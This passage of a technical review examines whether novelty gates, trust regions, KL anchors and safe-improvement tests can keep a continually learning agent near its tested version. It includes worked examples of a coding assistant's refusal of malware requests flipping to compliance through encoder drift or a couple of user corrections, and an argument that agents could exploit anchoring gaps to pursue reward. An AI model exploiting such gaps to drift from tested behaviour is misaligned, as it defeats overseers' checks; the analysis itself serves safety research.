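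TD-FALCON can also multiply each change by 1 − Q, which stops values from rising above 1. This factor also slows the fall of high values, whether or not they are still correct. If the network stored each new estimate in full, the factor would increase the number of updates needed for the switch in the password example from three to eleven. A value of exactly 1 could never fall, because the factor would be 0.

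### What vigilance governs in FALCON

In *Creating autonomous adaptive agents in a real-time first-person shooter computer game*, Wang and Tan (2014) used two networks to play one-on-one matches in Unreal Tournament 2004. TD-FALCON chose whether to explore, collect items, escape or fight, and a separate FALCON network chose weapons. The rewards for choosing behaviours were 1 for a kill, 0.75 for a hit, a health boost or a new weapon, and 0 for being killed.

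The agent couldn't see its opponent's health, so the same action in what looked like the same state might lead to a kill one time and the agent's death the next. Fuzzy ART handles such contradictions badly because it stores a reward as a pair of numbers, r and 1 − r, that learning can only lower. Conflicting results eventually lower both numbers so far that the category fails its reward test, and the network then creates a redundant category to replace it. Wang and Tan kept fuzzy ART's rule for states and actions but used a moving average for rewards.

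With the combined rules, the agent's average lead over a standard computer opponent reached 6.9 points, compared with 1.05 for the best version that used fuzzy ART throughout. Matches ended when one player reached 25 points, and the researchers ran each series of 30 matches 20 times. The agent played well because its stored rewards could increase or decrease, which also lets a familiar state acquire a new preferred action.

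Wang and Tan's default vigilance thresholds were 0.8 for states, 1 for actions and 0.2 for rewards. The state threshold determines which situations the agent treats as the same. At 0.7, the agent had fewer than 106 categories, which Wang and Tan call rules, and stopped improving after about 15 matches. At 0.9, it had more than 200 rules and did worse than at 0.8. Values of 0.77 and 0.83 gave much the same results as 0.8. The action threshold of 1 requires an exact match, so an existing rule keeps its action, and the agent changes what it does by preferring a different rule.

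The reward threshold comes closest to limiting that change. If a rule stores a reward q and the new reward is r, then

match = min(r, q) + min(1 − r, 1 − q) = 1 − |r − q|

A threshold of 0.2 accepts any new reward within 0.8 of the stored one. If the stored reward is 0.8, a reward of 0 just passes. Wang and Tan's learning rate for rewards was 0.1, so the stored value would fall to 0.72, as in the password example. The next reward is compared with 0.72, so the reward threshold limits only the change at each step.

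Raising that threshold to 0.9 would prevent the sudden switch, but only by preserving an outdated rule. A reward of 0 would fail the test, so the network would create a second rule for the same state and action, with a reward of 0, and leave the old rule at 0.8. When the agent next looked for the best reward, it would find the old rule and repeat the action that had just failed. A gradual decline in reward would still pass the test, because each new reward would be close to the latest stored value.

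Other designs separate actions from categories. Brito da Silva and colleagues describe unified ART, which uses fuzzy ART to sort states and keeps a separate table of values for each category and action. Rewards change the table directly. An extended version caps the stored preference for each action, but the preferences can still change order, and a small change in order is enough to change the action. AdaptiveResonanceLib builds TD-FALCON from separately chosen ART modules for states, actions and rewards, so a developer can combine a state memory that has a firm size limit with a reward memory that has none.

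Users often want an agent to learn quickly. Wang and Tan also gave an agent the rules it had learned against one opponent and sent it to face another on a different map. It reached the same level as an agent that started from nothing, but much sooner. An owner who permanently fixed every action would lose this faster learning.

### When the features move

The size limit applies to the features that the gate receives. In Wang and Tan's game, people had designed these features in advance, and ten of the eleven were simple yes-or-no facts, such as whether the opponent was in sight. A coding assistant would more likely get its features from an encoder, a deep neural network that turns each request into a list of numbers. If the encoder keeps learning, it can turn the same request into different numbers.

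Suppose the encoder produces one feature. Harmless scripting requests have values between 0.1 and 0.3 and belong to a category whose action is "write the code". One malware request has a value of 0.7 and belongs to a category whose action is "refuse". An update to the encoder then moves the malware request to 0.28, which is inside the harmless category's box, so the gate accepts it as familiar and the assistant writes the malware. Neither category has changed, so a record of category changes would not show this failure.

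Features can move even without a deep network. Fuzzy ART needs inputs between 0 and 1, and developers often scale each feature by the largest value seen so far. If a feature has ranged from 0 to 10 and a value of 20 arrives, the scaled version of every earlier value halves. The boxes stay where they were, so the same raw input now lands in a different place relative to them.

Freezing the encoder and the scaling satisfies the premise but reduces plasticity. If the frozen encoder gives two code libraries identical features, the gate can't separate them even at a vigilance of 1. A novelty threshold can also miss an important change in the situation if the fixed features don't reflect it. The shooter agent's features didn't include its opponent's health, for example, so a state could look familiar even when the right action was different.

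### When the threshold moves

Match tracking raises vigilance for one input after a wrong label. In its standard form, vigilance never goes below the baseline, so the size limit still holds. Brito da Silva and colleagues also describe a form that sets vigilance slightly below the failed match. Vigilance can then fall just under the baseline, which lets a box slightly exceed the limit.

Even the standard form can quickly change behaviour on inputs that existing categories already cover. Fuzzy ARTMAP, the version with labels, normally gives each category one permanent label. If the labels are actions, this seems to satisfy the premise that actions stay fixed, but a new category with a different action can still form inside an old category's box. For example, a box labelled "refuse" runs from (0.3, 0.4) to (0.5, 0.5), and a user supplies the input (0.31, 0.405) with the label "comply". The old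 box matches at 0.85 but has the wrong label, so vigilance rises just above 0.85 and the input creates a new category.

A second input, (0.49, 0.495), arrives with the same new label. The old box fails again, but the new category matches at 0.865 and expands to contain both inputs. Fuzzy ART prefers the smaller of two boxes that contain an input, so the new box, which covers 81% of the old one's area, now handles everything between the two inputs. Two corrections inside a familiar category have switched most of it from refusing to complying, although the old box keeps its original size and label.

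Other algorithms adjust the threshold as part of normal learning. *Fast reinforcement learning under uncertainties with self-organizing neural networks* presents a version of FALCON that adapts its reward vigilance using the values it has learned, so the threshold depends on the same experience it is supposed to screen. IDAT, which calculates its vigilance from recent inputs, has a similar weakness. An owner who relies on a size limit needs to know the lowest value the threshold can take, because that value sets the limit.

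### Attacks on a streaming learner

Cairns and colleagues tested fuzzy ARTMAP against deliberate attacks on four collections of small images. The attackers knew the trained model and could alter each pixel by up to 35% of its range. These attacks fooled the model on 89% to 100% of the images it had previously classified correctly. Weaker attacks did less damage. Averaged over changes from 5% to 35%, accuracy on such images was 61.5% for handwritten digits and 21.7% for USPS, a smaller collection of digits from American mail.

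The attacked images often passed the gate as familiar. On USPS, their average match was 0.987, compared with 0.997 for ordinary images, and both are far above the vigilance of 0.9. The attacks targeted a model that had finished learning, so the success rates measure recognition mistakes, not drift. During learning, though, a gate that accepts a disguised input as familiar will also let it update the wrong category.

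The researchers then trained the model further on attacked images. The results depended heavily on which version of the model the attacks had targeted. When the attacks targeted a fixed earlier version, average accuracy under direct attack fell from 61.5% to 14.8% on handwritten digits, even though the number of categories rose from 56,000 to 103,000. On USPS, it fell from 21.7% to 12.6%. But against attacks designed on a different network, the same training appeared to raise average accuracy on USPS from 48.4% to 63.8%. Cairns and colleagues conclude that testers must attack the final deployed version, since results for an earlier one can mislead.

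The best method created new attacks as the model changed, trained the model only on those that succeeded, and increased their strength in two stages. It modestly raised average accuracy under direct attack, from 21.7% to 28.2% on USPS and from 61.5% to 64.5% on handwritten digits.

Further training also changed what a low match score indicated. On USPS, a low match initially gave some warning of an attack: when an attacked image was paired with an ordinary one, the attacked image had the lower match 72% of the time. After training on successful attacks, this fell to 38%, worse than guessing, and attacked images had the higher average match (0.983 against 0.968). If an operator had set a low-match alarm using the version tested before the update, it would then have tended to flag ordinary images over attacked ones.

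At the same time, a measure of the smallest separation between categories with different labels fell by 78% on USPS. Vigilance can't prevent this, because it limits each box separately. Cairns and colleagues tried a second gate that blocked a category from expanding if it would overlap too much with categories that had a different label. At strict settings, it blocked every expansion and created a new category each time. A looser setting allowed about 23% of expansions, and average accuracy under attack fell from 26.2% to 11.9%. None of the settings they tried did better than ordinary training on fresh attacks.

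### The case for gates

Still, gates have an advantage over ordinary training. A gradient update to a deep network changes weights that many inputs share, and nobody can list in advance all the answers it will affect. An update to fuzzy ART changes one category, and the owner can calculate which inputs that category covers. Brito da Silva and colleagues count this readability among ART's main strengths.

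An owner can use the novelty threshold to keep a record of change. In the password example, the log would show one category in which the value of asking fell from 0.8 to 0.72 and then to 0.648. An alarm could sound before the third update changed the action. The owner could also count how many categories now prefer a different action from the tested version. One of Wang and Tan's best agents used 133 rules, which a person could read in an afternoon. Checking every one of 56,000 categories would still be possible, but it would require software.

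Localised updates also limit the speed of change. If switching a category always takes at least three updates, 30 updates can switch at most ten categories. This argument seems right, and it makes gates worth having for monitoring. But it sets no ceiling on change over months of use, and categories differ in importance, so three changed rules out of 133 could govern half of what the agent does.

### What a real bound would need

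To turn a gate into a bound on behaviour, an owner would have to freeze the encoder and its scaling, set a permanent minimum for vigilance, and use categories that are boxes or balls that can't drift. The owner would also have to give the tested version's categories priority over new ones. Otherwise, a smaller new box could take over their inputs, as in the refusal example.

The decisive addition is a limit on actions. Suppose that in every state the tested categories cover, the current action probabilities must stay within a total variation of ε from the tested version's. In states outside those categories, the agent may learn freely. If a share p of its decisions falls outside, then averaged over all its decisions,

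total variation from the tested policy ≤ (1 − p)ε + p

With ε = 0.05 and p = 0.02, the average is at most 0.069. If p rises to 0.3, the bound rises to 0.335. Nobody knows p before release, and it depends partly on which situations the agent's own actions lead to.

The owner can remove this uncertainty by making the agent use the tested policy in unfamiliar states. The average then can't exceed ε, but the agent no longer learns in new situations, and that learning was the main reason for having a gate that opens new categories. In both cases, the guarantee comes from ε, an anchored limit on the policy. Applying the same limit in every state would bound drift without a novelty threshold.

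## Limits on how far a policy may move

Reinforcement learning researchers have limited policy changes directly, without a novelty threshold, since at least 2002. They did so to keep updates from lowering the return, which is a different goal from keeping an agent close to its tested version.

### Mixing in a new policy slowly

An agent learns what its actions are worth from the states its current policy visits. Suppose a coding assistant finds that rewriting whole files seems to earn more reward than making small edits. Once it starts rewriting files, it will meet half-working programs it has rarely seen, and its estimates may be wrong there. *Safe Policy Iteration* explains that estimates made under one policy are useful for judging another if both lead to similar states, and that keeping the policies similar ensures this.

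The advantage of an action is the return from taking it once and then following the current policy, minus the current policy's value in that state. A greedy update switches everywhere to the action with the highest estimated advantage. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, warn that this can lower the return by up to 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest error in the value estimates. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, that is almost 200 times the error. Their alternative, conservative policy iteration, mixes in a candidate policy slowly:

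new policy = (1 − α) × old policy + α × candidate policy

Let A be the candidate policy's average advantage over the states that the old policy visits, and let rewards lie between 0 and R. In ordinary units of return, Kakade and Langford's safe choice for α, the probability that the new policy follows the candidate at each decision, is (1 − γ)²A/(4R). This choice guarantees a gain of at least (1 − γ)A²/(8R). With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, returns range from 0 to 100. If the candidate's actions are worth 10 points more on average, α is 0.00025, so the new policy follows the candidate in an average of one decision out of 4,000, and the guaranteed gain is 0.125 points.

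These small steps limit how far the policy can drift. Each update changes the policy by a total variation of at most α in any state. Suppose the agent stops when no candidate offers an average advantage of at least 10 points. Since the return can't exceed 100, the agent can make at most 800 updates, and its total variation from the starting policy can't exceed 800 × 0.00025 = 0.2. Larger advantages permit larger steps, but the limit still holds because the guaranteed gain grows with the square of the advantage.

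This ceiling can easily stop limiting the policy, though. If the agent continues until no candidate offers even 1 point, the same sum gives a ceiling of 2, which rules nothing out because total variation never exceeds 1. If the environment changes and the agent's return falls, the agent can improve again, and the count of updates starts over. The argument also needs accurate advantages. According to *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025), no version of conservative policy iteration had yet kept its guarantee for each step when a neural network or other approximation estimated the values.

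### Trust regions and the price of a guarantee

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended the guarantee from mixtures to any new policy. Their algorithm, TRPO, maximises a surrogate objective, which is an estimate of the new policy's return based on the old policy's experience:

L(new) = return(old) + Σₛ ρ(s) Σₐ new(a|s) A(s, a)

Here ρ(s) is the discounted number of visits the old policy makes to state s, and A(s, a) is the advantage of action a under the old policy. The surrogate accounts for the new policy's different actions but not for the different states those actions lead to. Schulman and colleagues subtract a penalty that covers the omission:

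return(new) ≥ L(new) − [4εγ/(1 − γ)²] × TV²

In this bound, ε is the largest absolute advantage and TV is the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any state. An agent that maximises the right-hand side at every update never lowers its return, provided that its advantage values are exact. The penalty contains 1/(1 − γ) twice because an early change of action can alter every later state, and each altered state can reduce the reward.

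Suppose that γ is 0.99, advantages are at most 1 and the KL divergence in each state is 0.01. Pinsker's inequality, TV² ≤ KL/2, then limits TV² to 0.005, so the penalty is 39,600 × 0.005 = 198. Returns span only 100 points, so the bound permits a loss greater than any that could occur. Schulman and colleagues used the looser inequality TV² ≤ KL, which gives 396. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites a tighter version of the bound with half the constant, which gives 99 when combined with Pinsker's inequality.

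Even a penalty of 99 is far too large to guarantee improvement, because with a total variation of at most 0.071 and advantages of at most 1, the surrogate can rise by at most 14.1 points. Under the tighter bound, the gain could exceed the penalty only if the KL were below about 0.0002. Schulman and colleagues recognised that their penalty would force very small steps, so TRPO replaces it with a fixed limit on KL. It also uses the average KL over the states visited instead of the largest KL in any state. TRPO usually improves steadily in experiments, but the theorem no longer guarantees this.

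A limit that holds in every state still restricts how far the return can fall. The difference between two policies' returns equals the discounted sum of the old policy's advantages along the new policy's path. In this example, each decision can lower that sum by at most 0.141 on average, so the return can't fall by more than 14.1 points. This calculation doesn't work for a limit on the average change across states, because the new policy may spend its time in the states where it has changed most. However, *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) derives a different worst-case loss for limits on average KL.

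Newer versions of the theory apply more widely but have the same weakness. Qi and colleagues adapt the bound to language models, where an answer has at most T tokens and rewards are not discounted. One of their penalties is 2ξT(T − 1)TV², where ξ is the largest possible absolute reward. For a 1,000-token answer with rewards between 0 and 1 and the same total variation per token, the penalty is about 10,000. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the guarantee holds for KL in either direction. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) extends it to a broad family of other distances between policies.

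### What clipping enforces

PPO, the algorithm that trained the simulated ant, avoids TRPO's computationally intensive calculations. For each action the agent took, PPO divides the action's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017, *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*). Under a rule called clipping, the training objective stops rewarding increases in this ratio above 1.2 if the action turned out better than average, and decreases below 0.8 if it turned out worse.

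Clipping removes the incentive to push the ratio further past the limit, but it doesn't stop the ratio from moving. The network uses the same weights for all actions, so training on other examples can still carry a clipped ratio further out. In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) found ratios above 4 on almost all their tasks, even though the limit was 1.2. In 25% to 45% of the samples they checked, depending on the task, the direction of the overall update could push a clipped ratio even further.

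Each ratio also covers only the action the agent took. Suppose the old policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the agent takes the first. A new policy with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 has a ratio of 1 for that action, but it has eliminated the third, so KL(old‖new) is infinite. Total variation is easier to control, because it couldn't exceed 0.1 if every action's ratio actually stayed between 0.8 and 1.2. According to *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022), bounded ratios can enforce a limit on total variation, but PPO's clipping doesn't enforce one on KL.

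Clipping helps agents learn, even though it isn't a firm limit. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues tested it on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty. Other settings can also restrain the policy. In *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (2021), a version of PPO with a low learning rate and no clipping kept the average KL divergence between successive policies small on all eight tasks.

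Clipping suits language models less well because they choose among many thousands of tokens. In an example from Qi and colleagues, a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. The ratio of its new probability to its old one is 100, so PPO clips it, although little probability has moved. If another token falls from 0.99 to 0.80, its ratio is 0.81 and PPO does not clip it, although 19% of the total probability has moved. Their algorithm limits an estimate of the actual divergence between the policies. Cai and colleagues multiply each action's contribution by its old probability. With KL as the distance, this raised average scores by 50% in mathematics and 14% in coding over the standard method.

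Both changes make it easier for rare actions to become common, which helps a model discover better answers but is a problem for a tester worried about one forbidden action. Under Cai and colleagues' KL rule with a threshold of 0.001, for example, an action with a probability of 0.0001 could become almost certain in a single update without triggering the limit.

### How quickly step limits run out

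TRPO and PPO both replace the reference policy after each round of updates, so their limits apply to each round separately. Suppose every round stays within a KL divergence of 0.01 in every state, which allows a total variation distance of up to 0.071. The sum of these distances could reach 0.99 after 14 rounds and 1.06 after 15. Total variation distance cannot exceed 1, so from the 15th round the summed bound no longer constrains the policy.

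In the worst case, a policy can drift almost as fast as the sum of its per-update limits allows. About 20 updates, each with a KL divergence of 0.01, can turn an assistant that refuses a request 99% of the time into one that complies 99% of the time. Updates often point in different directions and partly cancel out, but the step limit doesn't guarantee this.

Developers of language models often anchor the policy to a fixed base model, usually by subtracting from the reward a penalty of β times the policy's KL divergence from that model. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that the best policy under this objective multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the base model complies with a dangerous request 1% of the time and complying earns 1 point more than refusing. The best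 policy complies 2.7% of the time with β = 1 and 99.6% of the time with β = 0.1. Because a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty, an anchored limit needs a hard cap on the divergence.

### What a tight anchored limit still permits

A small limit on the change per action can allow a much larger change over a whole task. Suppose an owner permanently caps the KL from the tested version at 0.01 nats per action. The KL between the two versions' trajectories, meaning everything that happens during the task, is the expected sum of the KLs for the individual actions, so it can reach 1 nat over 100 actions.

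The KL for any single event can't exceed the KL for the whole trajectory. If an event has probability q with the tested version and p with the current one, then

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ 1

If an update may move a policy by at most 1 nat of KL divergence over a whole trajectory, an event that had a one-in-a-million chance under the old policy can reach a probability of about 9.5% under the new one. A one-in-a-billion event can reach about 6%. Rarity offers little protection because the divergence needed to make an event common grows only with the logarithm of how rare it was. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) approximates this divergence as p ln(p/q), where q is the event's old probability and p is its new one. To keep the one-in-a-million event below one in 100,000, the owner would have to limit the divergence over the whole trajectory to less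 than 0.0001 nats.

How much more likely an update can make a rare action depends on whether the cap applies to each action separately or to the average over the task. With a separate cap on each action, a probability of one in a million can rise only to about 0.16%. If the cap applies to the average, the agent can use the full nat on one decision and raise that probability to 9.5%.

Other distances penalise such changes more heavily. Chi-squared divergence squares each change in probability and divides the result by the original probability. A chi-squared limit of 1 on the trajectory would keep the probability of the one-in-a-million event below about one in 1,000. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) tested chi-squared penalties in five environments, applying them either to actions or to how often the agent visits each state. These penalties generally matched or beat KL penalties at preserving the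 true reward. An owner could also cap the ratio of each whole trajectory's new probability to its old one. With a cap of 10, no event could become more than ten times as likely.

All these calculations assume that the environment would respond to the same history with the same probabilities, whichever version is deployed. A trajectory's probability is the product of the agent's probabilities for its actions and the environment's probabilities for its responses, and the environment's part cancels out of the comparison only under this assumption. Users may still react differently to different answers, since the answers are part of the history. The assumption fails if, for example, word spreads that the new version is more permissive, and malware requests rise from 1% to 20% of all requests. This change alone adds about 0.43 nats per request, or 43 nats over 100 requests, even if the policy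 has stayed within its 1-nat limit.

### Why closeness to a trusted policy may not be enough

The anchor may also be unreliable. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that must stay close to a model that imitates people the designers trust. Suppose those people would never take a certain action, but the imitator is uncertain and gives it a probability of 0.5%. KL(people‖imitator) is only 0.005, so the imitator looks excellent. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has a KL of zero from it but an infinite KL from the people, because it takes the action 0.5% of the time and they never do.

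Cohen and colleagues argue that clever agents could exploit this gap. One hypothesis is that people behave normally until some unprecedented event, and then do whatever maximises the agent's reward. The existing data fits this hypothesis as well as it fits the hypothesis that people always behave normally. An ideal imitator that favours simple hypotheses would give the first one less weight but couldn't rule it out. If describing it takes 20 extra bits, it gets roughly a millionth of the weight of the ordinary hypothesis.

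The agent can therefore wait for the unprecedented event and then pursue reward for as long as it likes, which uses only about 20 bits, or 14 nats, of its limit in total. With a limit of 1 nat, it could still switch to pursuing reward about one time in ten, by the same calculation as for any one-in-a-million event. More training data helps very little. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of describing unprecedented events grows extremely slowly as experience accumulates.

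They also tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. An agent played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. The base model played the student and served as the agent's anchor. With a hard limit of 20 nats of KL divergence from the base model per 256-token conversation, the agent learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing either, which earned a neutral score of 0.5 each time. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few silences. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent stayed silent only some of the time. A language model used as a judge picked the base model's conversations over the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time.

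When conversations were longer but the total KL limit was still 20 nats, the agent was silent even more often, although its KL per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch total KL instead of KL per token.

The theory relies on an ideal reasoner that no computer can run, and the experiment didn't test every step of the theory. The theorem requires behaviour that is simple because it maximises reward, but the agent's silence was simple for a different reason. Kwa and colleagues add that the outcome depends on the kind of errors in the reward. If the errors are occasionally enormous, a policy can collect an extremely high reward with almost no KL divergence from the base model and be no more useful than that model. If extreme errors are rare enough, and errors are unrelated to true usefulness, optimising under a KL penalty still produces useful behaviour.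 Extreme errors seemed to be rare enough in the two reward models they examined, although they doubt that real errors are unrelated to usefulness.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference policy. Their pessimistic imitator uses every plausible model of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of the models assigns. If three models give an action probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0, it gets 0. With high probability, any agent within a given KL divergence of this imitator is at least as close to the trusted people. The imitator uses the leftover probability to ask a person for help, which it does less often as it learns. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator for a large model.

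Some readers think that even a perfect version would give up too much. In a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. Another argued that people can recognise a good result, such as a cure for malaria, even if they would never have thought of the steps. A third suggested also checking summaries of the agent's behaviour, because token-by-token KL may miss strange behaviour that a summary would reveal. The first commenter seems right about what would be lost, and Cohen and colleagues accept that their approach could limit superhuman performance.

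Anchoring an agent to its tested version avoids the problem of a poor imitation, because the reference is the exact version that evaluators examined. But evaluators see only a sample of its behaviour. A fault that appears on average once in 1,000 tasks has a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 tests, and a limit of 1 nat allows its rate to rise to about 22%.

### Requiring evidence before a change

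A different approach lets the policy move further but requires evidence that the move is safe. In high-confidence policy improvement, which Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh introduced in 2015, the learner uses part of its data to choose a candidate policy and the rest to test it. It deploys the candidate only if a lower confidence bound on the candidate's return exceeds the baseline's return.

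Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and the baseline averages 0.50. If the candidate averages 0.55 over 1,000 trial runs, a standard 95% lower bound is 0.51, so the candidate passes. But trial runs would mean using an unapproved policy, so the method instead reweights the baseline's past runs by how much more or less likely the candidate would have been to produce them. If these weights can reach 10, the same formula's margin of error grows from 0.04 to 0.39, and the candidate fails. The weights also multiply over a task, so if each of 100 actions is 10% more likely under the candidate, that run gets a weight of almost 14,000. In practice, the method favours candidates close to the baseline.

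Baseline bootstrapping, which Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes proposed in 2019, uses the baseline policy wherever data is scarce. For example, if the baseline chooses among three actions with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the data contains many examples of the first two but few of the third, the new policy must keep the third at 0.2 but may divide the other 0.8 in any way. This resembles a novelty threshold that sends unfamiliar cases back to the tested policy, but it applies to each action separately. It stops a rarely tried action from suddenly becoming common. However, a deployed agent keeps collecting data. If the rule requires 100 examples, an action with a probability of 0.001 will reach that number after about 100,000 visits to the state, and the rule will then no longer fix its probability.

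Both methods normally assume that the environment stays the same. In 2020, Chandak and colleagues developed a version for environments that change. It estimates how well a candidate would have done at different times in the past, fits a trend and deploys the candidate only if a lower bound on its predicted future return beats a safe baseline's. For example, a candidate with past scores of 0.60, 0.58, 0.56 and 0.54 averages 0.57, but its trend gives a forecast of 0.52. If the baseline is 0.55, a test based on the average would approve the candidate, while one based on the forecast would reject it. The method assumes that performance changes smoothly and that the agent's actions don't cause the change.

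These tests protect the return, but not necessarily the behaviour. If users reward an assistant for writing malware, a candidate that writes more of it will pass. The chance of error also accumulates with each update. If each update has a 5% chance of wrongly passing a harmful candidate, the guaranteed probability that none of 20 updates is harmful can fall to zero.

### Limiting the number of changes

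Some algorithms restrict how often the policy changes. UCRL2, which Jaksch, Ortner and Auer published in 2010, calculates a new policy only after the number of times it has tried some action in some state doubles. Doubling takes longer each time, so changes become rarer. With 10 states and five actions, UCRL2 uses at most about 860 policies in a million steps. Later algorithms for short, repeated tasks need fewer changes.

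A limit on the number of policy changes doesn't limit drift by itself, because a single change can reverse the whole policy. But combined with a limit on the size of each change, it bounds how far the policy can move from the tested version. If the owner allows ten updates, each with a total variation of at most 0.05 in any state, the final policy stays within 0.5 of the tested version. Having fewer versions also makes it more practical to evaluate each one before release. However, an agent with no updates left can't adapt, and in a changing environment no fixed number of updates is always enough.

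### Separate bounds for old and new tasks

A single limit on policy change treats old skills and new ones alike. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CRL-VLA*, derive separate bounds for them, for robot-control models that take camera images and spoken-style instructions as input. They write D for √(2 × average KL) between the old and new policies, and M for the largest advantage under the old policy among the states and actions that the new policy visits. Then

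change in return on old tasks ≤ [2γ/(1 − γ)²] × M_old × D_old

gain in return on new tasks ≤ [1/(1 − γ)] × M_new × D_new

The old-task bound covers changes in either direction and measures KL in the states the old policy visits. The new-task bound measures KL in the states the new policy visits. An agent can therefore change a lot on a new task while changing little on old ones, if the tasks involve different states. This agrees with Luo and colleagues' finding that only a KL limit on old inputs caps forgetting.

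With γ = 0.99, advantages of at most 1 and an average KL of 0.01, the theorem allows the old-task return to change by up to 2,800 points on a scale of 100. To guarantee a change below 10 points, the KL would have to be about 0.0000001. A KL of 0.01 also limits the gain on a new task to 14.1 points. At ordinary step sizes, the theorem therefore restricts how much the agent can learn in one update but gives no useful assurance about how much old-task performance it keeps.

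Zeng and colleagues try to control M_old by freezing a copy of the old value estimates and training the model to agree with them on stored data. But much of M_old, as their formula defines it, doesn't shrink as the estimates become more accurate. If rewards are at most 1 and values reach 100, the formula allows M_old to be 200 even with perfect estimates. The theory therefore suggests what to protect without showing how well the method protects it.

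The experiments are more encouraging. Zeng and colleagues combined PPO on the new task with the frozen value estimates and a KL penalty on stored states from earlier tasks. They tested two versions on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks. One version estimates the value of each state, and the other estimates the value of each action in a state. The table shows average success rates after the last task in two test settings.

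| Method | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Training on each task in turn | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| Replaying old data | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Training on all tasks together | 0.96 | 0.49 |
| CRL-VLA, state values | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| CRL-VLA, action values | 0.98 | 0.66 |

The best version differed between settings, and an owner wouldn't know in advance which to choose. In the first setting, the action-value version lost 0.03 from its peak on earlier tasks, while the state-value version lost 0.50. A moderate KL penalty worked best, since a weak one let the policy drift and a strong one limited new learning.

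The reference for each new task is typically the policy from the previous task, so the method limits how far the policy moves on each task, but the total change can keep growing over a long series of tasks.

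## When the agent's own actions change what it learns from

The robots in the CRL-VLA experiments worked through tasks that people had chosen in advance, and nothing a robot did could change what came next. A deployed agent helps to produce its own data. This self-induced shift can happen in three ways:

1. The environment keeps the same rules, but a changed policy leads the agent to different states, as when the coding assistant starts rewriting whole files.
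2. The learner's training targets move as it learns, because it calculates them from its own value estimates.
3. The environment or its users respond to the agent. Programmers who find that the assistant is usually right may stop checking its suggestions carefully and accept more bad ones.

In the first two cases, the right answer is still fixed, although the agent may never collect the data that would reveal it. In the third, the right answer can depend on the agent.

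### Mistakes the agent never revisits

Suppose programmers accept 70% of suggestions that use library A and 60% of those that use library B. The assistant estimates each rate from its own past results. After months of suggesting B, it tries A twice and programmers reject both suggestions, which has a 9% chance of happening. Its estimate is now 0% for A and about 60% for B. If it always suggests the library with the higher estimate from then on, it never tries A again, so its estimate for A is never corrected.

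The opposite mistake, overestimating A, corrects itself. If the assistant believes that programmers accept A 90% of the time and the truth is 50%, it keeps suggesting A until the rejections bring the estimate down. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain that an agent corrects overestimates by doing what looks best, but corrects underestimates only by exploring, which means trying actions that look worse. If the assistant picked a library at random for 1% of requests, it would try A about once in 200 requests and eventually recover. But many owners wouldn't want a deployed system to act at random, and they can't see the problem in the logs because the logs contain no recent suggestions of A.

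### Learning from another agent's experience

Deep networks make this worse, because training on the states an agent visits also changes its estimates for the actions it avoids. Ostrovski and colleagues studied the effect with pairs of agents, borrowing the design from a 1963 experiment by Held and Hein. In that experiment two young animals saw the same scenes, but only the one that controlled the pair's movements developed adequate vision.

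The "active" agent played Atari games and learned as usual. The "passive" agent had the same kind of network with different starting weights, and trained on the same batches of the active agent's experience in the same order. Both used Double-DQN, an algorithm that trains a deep network to estimate the value of each action. The passive agents generally failed to learn well from data that was good enough for the active agents, which Ostrovski and colleagues call the tandem effect. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average across 57 games.

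A stricter version gave both agents the same starting weights. The researchers trained one agent, copied it, and froze the original, which kept playing while the copy trained on the results. Although the copy started with a good policy and learned from stationary data generated by that same policy, its performance fell rapidly in all but the easiest games. Its estimates stayed accurate for the actions in the data, but it overestimated some rarely tried actions and then chose them when tested.

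When 10% to 20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, the performance gap between it and the other agent shrank substantially, and with half, it disappeared. More training on the other agent's data made the passive agent perform worse. These results count against training each new version only on logs from the tested version, although that plan seems cautious. Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture that deep reinforcement learning for control is unstable on almost any fixed data, unless something else strongly restrains the network. That may be too strong a claim, because agents in earlier work learned well offline from all 200 million transitions of a training run. The agents here used only the latest million, and storing more transitions slowed the decline.

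### Moving targets and policy churn

Double-DQN also has moving targets because, like TD-FALCON, it updates its values from its own estimates. An error in those estimates can spread to a state the agent knows well. If the next state is worth 0.6 but the network values an untried action there at 0.9, then with a discount factor of 0.99 and no immediate reward, the target for the current state becomes 0.89 instead of 0.59.

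In the tandem experiments, moving targets amplified errors but were not their main cause. When the passive agent used targets from the active agent's network, it stopped overestimating relative to its partner but still played much worse in most games. The copied agents also failed when they learned directly from the returns in the data, without estimated targets.

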